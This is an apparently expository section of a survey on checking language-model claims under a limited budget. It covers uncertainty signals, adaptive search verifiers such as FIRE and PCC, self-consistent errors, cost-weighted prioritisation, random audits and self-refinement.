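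### Probes, and how to compare signals

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) whether an answer is correct. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a three-layer network on the hidden state at the last token of the answer. Unlike the other signals, a probe needs training examples already marked right or wrong, and it may work less well on subjects those examples don't cover.

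Researchers usually compare signals by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a signal rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. If a signal scores below 0.5, a verifier that follows it will tend to check correct answers before wrong ones.

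Different uncertainty signals often select different claims. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took the 10 percent of questions that each signal ranked as most uncertain for the model Qwen2.5-32B. The published overlap implies that the lists for semantic entropy and P(True) shared only about 15 percent of their questions, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance.

No uncertainty signal is clearly the best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested three of them with GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among samples, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance.

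### Searching only when the verifier is unsure

SAFE, the search-based checker, runs a fixed number of searches for every claim. FIRE (Xie, Xing et al., 2024) searches only when needed. At each step, the verifier reads the claim and any evidence found so far, then either gives a verdict or writes another search query. It starts with no evidence, so it can judge a familiar claim from memory. If it reaches the search limit, it must give a verdict based on the evidence it has.

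The uncertainty here is the verifier's, not the generator's. The two are closely related if the same model does both jobs.

Compared with earlier fact-checking systems, FIRE cut the cost of running the language model by a factor of 7.6 and the cost of searching by a factor of 16.5, on average, with slightly better accuracy. On one set of 631 claims, FIRE accepted 26 percent of the false claims with GPT-4o-mini, at a cost of $0.63, and 25 percent with o1-preview, at a cost of $146. Xie and colleagues noticed that the models were sometimes confident without good reason, so they tried variants that require at least one or two searches per claim.

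Wang and colleagues replaced FIRE's reliance on the model's own report of its confidence with two measurements. They call the method Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency, or PCC. To measure certainty, PCC asks the verifier whether the claim is true or false and adds up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "true" (p_T) and those that mean "false" (p_F):

τ = |p_T − p_F|

PCC makes an exception when the two most likely tokens have the same meaning, such as "True" and "true", and sets τ to 1. This can overstate the certainty. If "True" has a probability of 0.35, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.32, the combined probability of the two true tokens is only 0.36 higher than that of "False", but PCC treats the verdict as completely certain.

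To measure consistency, the verifier writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and several on the assumption that it is false. An NLI model then estimates the probability that an explanation from one set contradicts an explanation from the other. If φ is the average over all pairs, in both directions, then

γ = 1 − φ

Given the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a well-informed model will say that the capital is Canberra even when told to assume that the claim is true. Its explanations agree, so γ is high. If the model argues for whichever side it is given, γ is low.

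Two thresholds, which Wang and colleagues set by looking at the distribution of scores, divide the claims into four groups:

| Certainty | Consistency | What PCC does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Gives a verdict from memory, without searching |
| High | Low | Searches for evidence on the point where the explanations contradict each other most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing, then searches for it |
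| Low | Low | Starts a deep search, with repeated queries and reviews of the evidence |

The table compares PCC, FIRE and SAFE, all run with GPT-4o, on three sets of claims. SciFact contains scientific claims, and FELM-WK contains language models' claims that require world knowledge. Each cell gives the F1 score for true claims, followed by the score for false claims.

| System | SciFact | FELM-WK | HoVER |
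|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| FIRE | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.39 / 0.66 |
| PCC | 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.52 / 0.76 |

PCC had the best score in every column, but the SciFact and HoVER samples had fewer than 200 claims each, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Some of the advantage could come from the deep search, which FIRE lacks. But PCC also beat FIRE when both used the same search module and differed only in how they decided to search. The gain was largest for a weak verifier. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the F1 score for false claims on FELM-WK rose from 0.23 to 0.66, while with GPT-4.1 it rose from 0.65 to 0.68.

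The case for combining certainty and consistency is weaker. PCC's overall confidence score, the harmonic mean of the two, was better calibrated than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but consistency alone was better calibrated than the overall score in nine of them.

Which kind of search works better also depends on the claim's group. For claims with high certainty and low consistency, searching for the disputed point gave macro-F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.67, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for a deep search. For claims with low certainty and high consistency, the paper's text contradicts its table about which search did better on two of the three datasets.

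### Three ways to choose, at the same budget

These results don't show how much better it is to choose claims by uncertainty than at random. Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *SimulRAG*. Their system answers questions about climate, influenza outbreaks and city traffic. It writes five answers to each question, splits them into claims, merges duplicates, checks a fixed share of the claims by running a scientific simulator, and corrects those that the simulator contradicts.

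The uncertainty signal is a form of agreement. The system draws a graph that links each claim to every answer that supports it, and measures how close the claim is to everything else in the graph. In a connected graph with n nodes, the confidence in a claim is

conf = (n − 1) / (sum of the distances from the claim to all other nodes)

Suppose there are five answers and three claims. All five answers support one claim, and only the first answer supports the other two. The widely supported claim is one step from each answer and two steps from each of the other claims, so its confidence is 7/9, or 0.78. Each of the others has a confidence of 7/17, or 0.41, so the system would check those first.

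The table gives the F1 score for the resulting claims, averaged over the three subjects and two generators (GPT-4o and a Claude model).

| How the system chose claims | 15% checked | 25% checked | 45% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.693 | 0.707 | 0.736 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 0.673 | 0.706 | 0.741 |
| Least agreement among answers | 0.704 | 0.724 | 0.766 |
| Least agreement, among claims the simulator can test | 0.724 | 0.758 | 0.814 |

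At the smallest budget, selecting claims by stated confidence did worse than selecting them at random in five of the six combinations of subject and generator. Selecting by agreement did better than random selection in all six, but by no more than 0.021. On the traffic questions, its advantage was never more than 0.005.

The last row adds a filter in which GPT-4o reads the simulator's handbook and excludes claims that the simulator can't test. This removed between 35 and 50 percent of the claims, depending on the subject. At every budget, the filter improved the average score more than switching from random selection to agreement did. A verifier should therefore also consider whether a check is likely to settle the claim. For example, a web search can't settle a claim about an unpublished document, however uncertain the generator was.

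### Errors that a model repeats

All methods based on agreement assume that a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Chen and colleagues argue that these methods measure how tightly a model's answers cluster, and that answers can cluster tightly around a wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues studied such cases. For each question, they recorded the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then sampled 15 more answers. They call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples have the same meaning as the original, and an *inconsistent error* otherwise.

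Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes as models get bigger.

They also measured how well each signal separates wrong answers from correct ones. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

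| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

When a model repeats an error in every sample, semantic entropy goes from one of the best signals to slightly worse than chance. This follows almost directly from its definition, because the entropy is then close to zero and no correct answer can score meaningfully lower. The other signals also decline, which is more informative because it doesn't follow from the definition. Even the hidden states carry less information about these errors.

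In the earlier example of a report with 40 claims, 4 errors and a budget of 10 checks, suppose three of the errors are inconsistent and one is self-consistent. Ranking claims by disagreement might put the three inconsistent errors in the top ten, but it will put the self-consistent error at the bottom, among the facts the model always gets right. Ten random checks would have a one in four chance of including that error, which is a reason to use some of the budget on random checks.

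The wrong reliability coefficient of 0.974 could easily be an error of this type. If a research agent's notes attach the number to the wrong questionnaire, every new draft based on those notes is likely to repeat the mistake.

PCC does not search when the verifier makes a self-consistent error. Suppose a verifier has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It will give "true" a high probability, and its explanations will name Sydney whichever assumption it is told to make. Because certainty and consistency are both high, PCC accepts the claim without a search. Wang and colleagues do not report an error rate for the claims that PCC judges from memory, so it isn't clear how often this happens. FIRE has the same weakness when a confident verifier decides not to search.

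### Why a model might repeat an error

A model can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then put them in other, harmless prompts. Some of the answers became wrong, and between 9 and 43 percent of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model and the setting. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

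To test whether the models contained the correct information, researchers adjusted their internal activations in a direction associated with true answers. This removed up to 22 percent of the errors on questions that a model could answer, and less than 8 percent on questions that it couldn't. Existing methods for preventing errors did unusually badly on high-certainty errors. A probe trained on these errors did better than the general methods, but only by 1 to 5 percent. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) likewise found that many high-certainty errors recur across different settings, and that existing remedies have little effect on them.

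A verifier can learn more by rephrasing a question than by repeating it, because wording can change the answer. Ding tried a version of this with 48 GPQA questions, changing only the order of the four options. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in 56 percent of cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 35 percent. Some of the apparent agreement had come from a preference for certain positions in the list. But rephrasing doesn't expose every error. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that depend on the prompt from those that persist across prompts, and concludes that measuring uncertainty cannot deal with the persistent ones. Finding those may require checking the text against outside sources.

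More capable models can be worse in this respect. In Ding's main experiment, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on 77 percent of the GPQA questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48 percent of those questions. GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did, but its answers were no more accurate. A smaller test of Claude models had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same level of agreement on 88 percent of 48 questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong, compared with 20 percent at that level for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model. The questions are deliberately hard, and a few may have faulty answer keys, so the error rates for ordinary claims are probably much lower.

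*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were also more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes about it. This makes consistency less useful for choosing which claims to check, because a verifier has to rank the claims of one model.

Reasoning may be part of the cause. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. He sampled eight answers per problem and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If n answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular answer a, this is

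C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

For example, if five answers are wrong and four of them are the same, C is 12/20, or 0.6. Reasoning increased C in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA.

Reasoning also made errors less common, reducing the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 37 to 14 percent. Agreement remained a good signal overall. Across the eight models in the study, the entropy of the sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88. But AUROC covers all errors together, so it can be high even if the signal misses every self-consistent error, as long as those are a minority.

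The same experiment gives a reason for caution about token probabilities. Althoubi trained a simple linear model to predict correctness from six signals. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher probability for the answer token counted in favour of the answer without reasoning, but against it with reasoning switched on. That weight was fitted alongside five other signals, so a higher probability might not predict a wrong answer when used alone. But a rule tuned on a model in one mode may fail in the other. On datasets it had not been trained on, the linear model did no better than agreement alone.

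### Adding a second model

Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors differ between models. When they gave Llama-3.1-70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error, it consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of them.

Their *cross-model probe* uses this difference. It feeds the generator's answer into a second model and trains another probe on that model's hidden states. If s_M is the error score from the generator's probe and s_V is the score from the second model's probe, the combined score is

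score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

The value of λ, a number between 0 and 1, is chosen by testing different values on separate data. The second model processes the answer only once, which takes much less compute than sampling 10 or 20 new answers.

With probes trained on a different dataset, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Gains ranged from 0.05 to 0.10 across four generators and two datasets. This recovers part of the loss, but the combined probe still scored higher on the Llama model's inconsistent errors, at 0.94.

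Larger second models helped more. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, adding a model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.83 to between 0.84 and 0.85, while adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.88. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best value of λ was 1, so the generator's own hidden states added nothing useful. The score is then a second model's judgment of the answer rather than a measure of the generator's uncertainty, and a verifier could use it even with a commercial generator whose hidden states are not available.

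The 9.6 percent figure comes from a single pair of models and leaves out cases where the second model makes the same error only some of the time. Other pairs may share more errors. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the Claude model, although each comparison covered only 12 to 15 questions.

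## Dividing a limited budget of checks

An uncertainty signal can suggest which claims are likely to be wrong, but a verifier with a limited budget also has to account for how much each error would matter, whether the check would catch it, and how much of the budget the check would use. A wrong dose in a medical summary, for example, matters more than a wrong page number.

### The value of a check

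The value of checking a claim is the harm that the check can be expected to prevent. Let p be the probability that the claim is wrong, h the harm it does if it is wrong and stays in the text, and c the probability that the verifier catches the error. (c is one minus the false acceptance rate for errors of that kind.) Without a check, the expected harm is p × h. With a check, the error survives only if the verifier misses it, so the expected harm falls to p × h × (1 − c). The check therefore prevents

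p × h − p × h × (1 − c) = p × h × c

Dividing by the cost of the check, k, gives the value per dollar:

priority = (p × h × c) / k

Here is the rule applied to three claims, with invented numbers:

| Claim | p | h | c | k | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication year of a cited study | 0.10 | 1 | 0.9 | $0.05 | 1.80 |
| The report's headline finding | 0.05 | 20 | 0.8 | $1.00 | 0.80 |
| A reliability coefficient | 0.20 | 2 | 0.5 | $1.00 | 0.20 |

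A ranking by p alone would start with the coefficient, which comes last under the full rule.

Working down the list until the money runs out is the best policy when all checks cost the same, but not always when costs differ. A verifier with exactly one dollar would check the publication year first, preventing 0.09 units of harm, and then could not afford to check the headline finding, which would have prevented 0.80. Choosing the best set of items under a spending limit is called the knapsack problem. Working down the list comes close to the best answer when each check costs little compared with the budget.

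*Which reported inputs govern molecular docking reproducibility?* (Ha, 2026) proposes a similar rule for deciding which published docking calculations to rerun. These calculations simulate how a drug molecule fits into a protein. One version of the rule multiplies uncertainty, impact and risk, then divides by cost. Another adds the first three with weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Ha calls the weights provisional and tested neither version.

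Ha suggests measuring uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest when a claim is equally likely to be right or wrong. Under the rule above, priority keeps rising with p because the rule assumes that an unchecked claim stays in the text. An editor who can delete claims doesn't need to check one that is 95 percent likely to be wrong. If deleting a correct claim does harm d, the editor's expected loss without a check is the smaller of p × h, from keeping the claim, and (1 − p) × d, from deleting it. Even a perfect check can't save more than that loss, which also peaks at p = 0.5 when h and d are equal.

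False rejections matter too if the system automatically deletes or rewrites whatever the verifier rejects. With a false rejection rate of r, the net value of a check is

p × h × c − (1 − p) × d × r

Suppose one claim in ten in a report is wrong, and a verifier catches 80 percent of errors but rejects 10 percent of correct claims. If rejecting a correct claim does as much harm as missing an error, checking a random claim prevents 0.08 units of harm on average and causes 0.09. The verifier should therefore check only claims with more than an 11 percent chance of being wrong, or a person should review its rejections.

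At least one paper has directly tested using the probability of a successful repair to choose which answers to check. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares ranking answers by risk alone with ranking them by risk multiplied by how much a review could repair. In a pilot with 200 items and a budget of 20 percent, including repair barely changed the exposure to wrong answers, from 0.640 to 0.630, but improved a second measure, on which lower is also better, from 0.750 to 0.640. In the main experiment, however, another measure worsened from 0.549 to 0.668, so the choice between the rankings depends on which losses matter.

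### Where importance scores come from

Of the four terms, harm is the one designers usually guess. The simplest approach is to have a language model rank the claims by importance. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) does this because existing factuality scores barely distinguish errors in key information from errors in minor details. The ranking must then be turned into weights. With ten claims, one could give the first a weight of 10 and the last a weight of 1, but nothing shows that the first is ten times as important as the last. In the paper's own words, "it is not entirely clear where the weight values come from".

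*MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question, splits their answers into claims, merges the duplicates, and gives a claim more weight the more models mention it. This measures how standard a fact is, which is different from how much harm an error would do. A rare drug interaction that only one model mentions could be the most important fact in the answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights facts by relevance and salience, mainly to penalize leaving out an important fact more than leaving out a minor one.

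A reviewer can sometimes measure an input's importance directly, by changing only that input and seeing how far the result moves. Ha did this for docking. Using a different structure of the same protein changed the docking score by a median of 1.02 kilocalories per mole, while changing the random seed or the size and position of the search region changed it by 0.08 or less. A reviewer of a docking paper should therefore check the protein structure before the search settings. The same test could work for a report whose conclusion comes from a calculation, such as a cost estimate. It is harder to apply to a biography, where most claims don't feed into any single result.

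A false claim can also do harm through other claims that depend on it. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) linked each error in the work of deep research agents to later errors that built on it. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to others arose in the first third of the research process, which is a reason to check early findings before the agent continues. But such chains may be uncommon. Even on 100 queries chosen because they tend to produce errors, fewer than 2 percent of the agents' planned steps rested on an earlier false claim.

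### What checks cost

For *VEX-Bench*, Huang and colleagues recorded the cost of generating an article with each of seven models and estimated the cost of fact-checking it using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web searches. The table shows five of the seven models.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing, in cents | Checking, in cents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
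| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |

The cost of checking hardly varies, so the ratio between the cost of checking and the cost of generating the text depends mostly on the latter. If generation gets cheaper faster than searching does, a fixed budget will cover a smaller share of the output.

These articles were deliberate misinformation, often with invented experts, so ordinary reports may cost less to check. The checking costs are estimates based on the number of searches and the length of the agent's transcripts. Searches made up almost two thirds of the total cost. A verifier could save much of that by storing the sources it has read, or by checking together the claims that cite the same paper.

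Some errors can be caught without a language model. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares tools for checking citations and finds that language models cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based programs, which run locally for a fraction of a cent per entry. Verifiers that work as agents cost another two to five times more without a matching gain in accuracy. More expensive models also didn't always raise fewer false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7, the most expensive per entry, had a middling false alarm rate, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the cheapest, had the second lowest. *HALLMARK* concludes that language models are worth using to check citations mainly where errors are common or where people review the rejections.

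### Ten checks for forty claims

In the earlier example of a report with 40 claims, 4 errors and 10 random checks, the 30 percent chance of missing every error is the chance that all four are among the 30 unchecked claims:

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) ≈ 0.30

Suppose the generator had low confidence in two of the errors and high confidence in the other two, which are self-consistent. Ten checks allocated by uncertainty would find the low-confidence pair but miss the high-confidence pair, and raising the budget to 20 probably wouldn't change that.

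The verifier could instead check the top seven claims and pick three at random from the other 33. If both hesitant errors are in the top seven, it still finds them, and the random checks find an average of 3 × 2/33 = 0.18 more errors per report. If one of the hesitant errors ranks ninth, the verifier will probably miss it and do worse than if it had checked the top ten.

The random checks are useful mainly because they reveal errors that the ranking misses. Three checks provide little information about a single report, since they find no errors 82 percent of the time. But over 100 similar reports, 300 random checks would find about 18 errors, a rate of 6 percent. At that rate, the 33 claims outside the top seven would contain about two missed errors per report. A verifier that only followed the ranking would have no evidence of them.

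The calculations so far assume a perfect verifier. Confident errors are often harder to judge as well as to select, so the table assumes that the verifier accepts 20 percent of the hesitant errors and 60 percent of the confident ones. It gives the average number of errors caught per report.

| How the ten checks are used | Perfect verifier | Imperfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 1.00 | 0.60 |
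| All by uncertainty | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Seven by uncertainty, three at random | 2.18 | 1.67 |

The imperfect verifier also makes the estimate of missed errors too low. It accepts most of the confident errors it checks, so the random checks would give an estimate of 0.8 missed errors per report outside the top seven instead of 2. The random part of the budget therefore needs the most reliable verifier available, which may be a person.

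### What a clean result is worth

When a partial check finds no errors, the reader still has to decide whether to trust the whole text. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a clean result should count. Their model has two kinds of text. A reliable one contains no errors, and an unreliable one contains f errors among n claims. A perfect verifier checks b claims at random. The probability that an unreliable text passes is

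q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If the probability that the text is reliable was π before the check, then after a pass it is

P(reliable | pass) = π / [π + (1 − π) × q]

The *Predictive Value of Pass* is the probability that a report is reliable, given that it passed its checks. In the 40-claim example, the probability q that ten randomly chosen checks miss all four errors is 0.30. If the report was equally likely to contain four errors or none, ten clean checks raise the probability that it is reliable from 50 to 77 percent.

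Suppose a text is equally likely to contain two errors or none, and randomly chosen claims are checked without finding an error. Reaching 80 percent confidence that the text has none takes 5 checks if it contains 10 claims and 40 if it contains 80. Reaching 90 percent takes 7 and 53 checks. When a text is long and errors are few, the probability q that b checks miss all f errors among n claims is approximately e^(−bf/n). For a given number of errors, the number of checks therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of claims to keep q the same.

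Bańka and Chudziak also built texts from claims in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, and ran five random checks on each. As the texts grew from 10 claims to 80, with two errors in each unreliable text, the share of all texts that passed rose from 61 to 94 percent. The probability that a passing text was reliable fell from 82 to 53 percent. Padding a text with true statements can therefore help it pass and make passing weaker evidence of reliability. When errors instead stayed at 20 percent of the claims as the texts grew, that probability fell only to 76 percent. The experiment used the dataset's labels in place of a verifier, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show what would happen with real reports.

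Real verifiers make mistakes, which weakens the result in two ways. If the verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong claims, five clean checks of a 10-claim text give a probability of 75 percent instead of 82. The formula also assumes that a reliable text always passes, but false rejections make this less likely with every extra check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives limits on the number of checks for a person who questions a model about its claims. The target for false acceptances sets the minimum, and the target for true acceptances sets the maximum. The paper also shows that several small checks can meet both targets when one check of the whole claim can't, provided that each small check is easy enough to carry out.

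The formula applies only to random checks. If the verifier checks the ten most uncertain claims and any errors are in the confident ones, the text passes whether or not it is reliable, so passing should not make the reader trust it more.

### How much a cheap screen can add

A ranking is a cheap screen for an expensive check, and there is a limit to how much it can help. *Epistemic Throughput*, by You, derives a bound on the share of checks that find a target:

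hit rate ≤ p + √(ln 2 / 2) × √(J × K / B)

Here p is the share of items that are targets, K is the number of items screened, B is the number of checks, and J is the information, in bits, that the screen gives about whether an item is a target. With 4 errors in 40 claims and 10 checks, the bound on the hit rate becomes 0.1 + 1.18 × √J. Tripling the hit rate from 10 to 30 percent, as in the earlier example where the ten checks included three of the four errors, therefore requires J to be at least 0.03 bits. The bound is loose, and a direct calculation gives 0.09 bits. That is only a fifth of the 0.47 bits needed to identify every error, so a fairly poor screen can be very useful.

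Screening more items for the same number of checks helps only modestly if the scores follow a bell curve. Widening the pool from 100 times the number of checks to 10,000 times then raises the gain per check by about 40 percent. The increase is much larger if the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that a few items score far above the rest. With one such distribution, the same change would triple the gain per check. A citation to a paper that doesn't exist could produce a heavy tail because it is rare but almost conclusive evidence of an error, while a slightly better average confidence score would help less.

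You's model leaves out some things that matter in practice. It assumes that the items are independent, that every check uses the same amount of the budget, and that the verifier chooses all the checks at once, without using the first few results to choose the rest.

### Tests of selective checking

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a model should check all its answers or only some. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, solved a problem, and a separate program then decided whether to keep the answer or have Qwen check it. To check an answer, Qwen had to run at least two tests, such as substituting the answer back into the equation, and change it only if a test failed. Dip and colleagues trained the program to predict whether a check would repair the answer. This prediction combines two terms of the rule: the chance that the answer is wrong and the chance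 that the check succeeds.

MATH500 contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school word problems. "Spoiled" is the share of all answers that were correct until a check changed them.

| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | Spoiled | Tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Spoiled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 59.0% | 0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 0% | 1,180 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 2.2% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 1.3% | 2,932 |
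| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 0% | 1,335 |
| No checks, longer first attempt | 76.0% | 0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 0% | 1,157 |

Selective checking turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones than checking every answer did, with similar or better accuracy. On GSM8K, it checked only 3 percent of the answers. Checking all of them did not improve accuracy, because the checks broke as many answers as they fixed.

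But doubling the length limit on the first attempt worked as well as selective checking and used fewer tokens. Many of the original failures happened because Qwen reached the limit before it finished. On GSM8K, 38 of the 1,319 attempts were cut off. Checking raised accuracy on those from 16 to 53 percent, but lowered it on the completed attempts from 95.7 to 94.6 percent. Selective checking was therefore partly a way of finding unfinished attempts. A simple program that selected attempts using features such as the token count and whether the attempt had finished did almost as well as a trained language model. This may not work on a finished report, where errors don't show up in such features.

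On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 72.3 percent. The checks changed 5.9 percent of the answers from right to wrong and only about 1.8 percent from wrong to right. Asking each question five times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, using about five times the original computation.

A system can also choose how thoroughly to check an answer. *BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026) uses three levels of checking for questions about company accounts. The lowest returns the answer unchecked. The middle level looks for obvious slips, such as a figure copied from the wrong year. The highest solves the problem again without seeing the original answer, does the arithmetic with a calculator, and compares the results.

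Their program learns from examples on which all three levels have been run. For each example, the target is the level with the highest value of

correct − λ × cost

where "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much accuracy is worth in tokens. Suppose the three levels cost 1, 2 and 5 units and λ is 0.05. If only the highest level repairs an answer, it scores 0.75, and no check scores −0.05. If the answer was already right, no check wins with 0.95. No check also wins if none of the levels can repair the answer, since the money would be wasted. This saves tokens, but the reader then gets a wrong answer that nobody has examined.

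Jenq and Shen tested six models, from Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.4. On every model, choosing a level for each answer gave better accuracy with the same resources than using one level throughout. In some cases it was also more accurate than using the highest level on every answer, which sometimes changed correct answers. The first checks brought the largest gains. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat, because Jenq and Shen trained many versions of the program and drew the curve through those that did best on the test questions, while each fixed level had only one result.

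### When one ranking is not enough

A single ranking works only if the same score means the same thing for every item. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) shows that it may not. The experiments used Python programming and mathematics problems, with an uncertainty score based on token probabilities. One policy divided each answer's score by the expected cost of checking it and applied a single threshold to all the answers. Another sorted the answers into four groups by expected cost and set a separate threshold for each.

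The table shows the share of checked answers that were wrong when the budget was 20 percent of what checking every answer would require.

| Model and task | Random choice | One threshold | Four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 54.6% | 61.0% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, programming | 63.8% | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, programming | 52.7% | 54.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 24.6% | 38.4% | 30.8% |
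| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 60.8% | 77.4% | 75.8% |

On Qwen's programming answers, the single threshold led the policy to check less where errors were more common. It checked 15 percent of the most expensive quarter, where 71 percent of the answers were wrong, and 31 percent of the cheapest quarter, where 42 percent were wrong. In the most expensive quarter, the uncertainty score had no statistically significant correlation with the errors. With separate thresholds, the policy checked 19 percent of each of these quarters. A method that kept adjusting a single ranking as results came in did no better overall than the fixed threshold, so the problem wasn't a lack of tuning.

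Separate thresholds made results worse on the mathematics problems at this budget. Yang's remedy is to test both policies on a sample of answers with known results, and use separate thresholds only if they do at least as well there and the groups really differ. This kept most of the gains on programming and avoided the losses on mathematics. However, the measure counts every check equally, whatever its cost, so it doesn't show which policy finds more errors per dollar.

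The contents of a research report might divide naturally into numbers, quotations and causal claims. A score that works well for dates could be nearly useless for causal claims, and a single ranking would then assign them too few checks.

### When people choose the checks

The verifier is often a person with time for only a few searches. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people AI-written texts to check before passing them to a teammate, with five checks per text. Each person used two interfaces, both based on the same statistical model of the generator's uncertainty. One labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, marked specific doubtful details, listed them in order of priority, explained what might be wrong with each, and suggested how to check it.

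U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check. On average, they used 0.13 of their five checks on material that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their verdicts on the claims they checked were right 72.5 percent of the time with U-Lens and 62.5 percent with the labels, but that difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that U-Lens made people better at judging what they found.

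Thirteen participants said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have assumed were correct, such as a person's birthplace. But six worried that following the list broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One of them said that if an error was in a sentence U-Lens had not marked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

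## When a model checks its own work

A developer can ask the generator to look for its own mistakes instead of giving a person a list of doubtful details. This requires no second model and no reviewer, but the generator has to work out where an error might be as well as judge whether there is one.

### Asking for problems

The best-known method of this kind is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which uses one model with separate prompts for drafting, feedback and revision. The feedback prompt includes the draft and examples of feedback that points to a particular phrase and suggests a change. The program repeats the feedback and revision steps up to four times, keeping the earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt. In one example, the model writes a slow loop to add the numbers from 1 to N, then points to the loop in its feedback and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2.

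The model selects what to examine as it writes the feedback, with no guidance on where to look, so a passage it doesn't mention goes unchecked. There is no list of what it skipped.

Self-checking works well when almost any part of a draft could be better. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first attempts by 74.6 to 25.4 percent. On school math problems, though, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent, and ChatGPT's from 74.8 to 75.0 percent. In 94 percent of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. About 25 percent of its first answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong answers.

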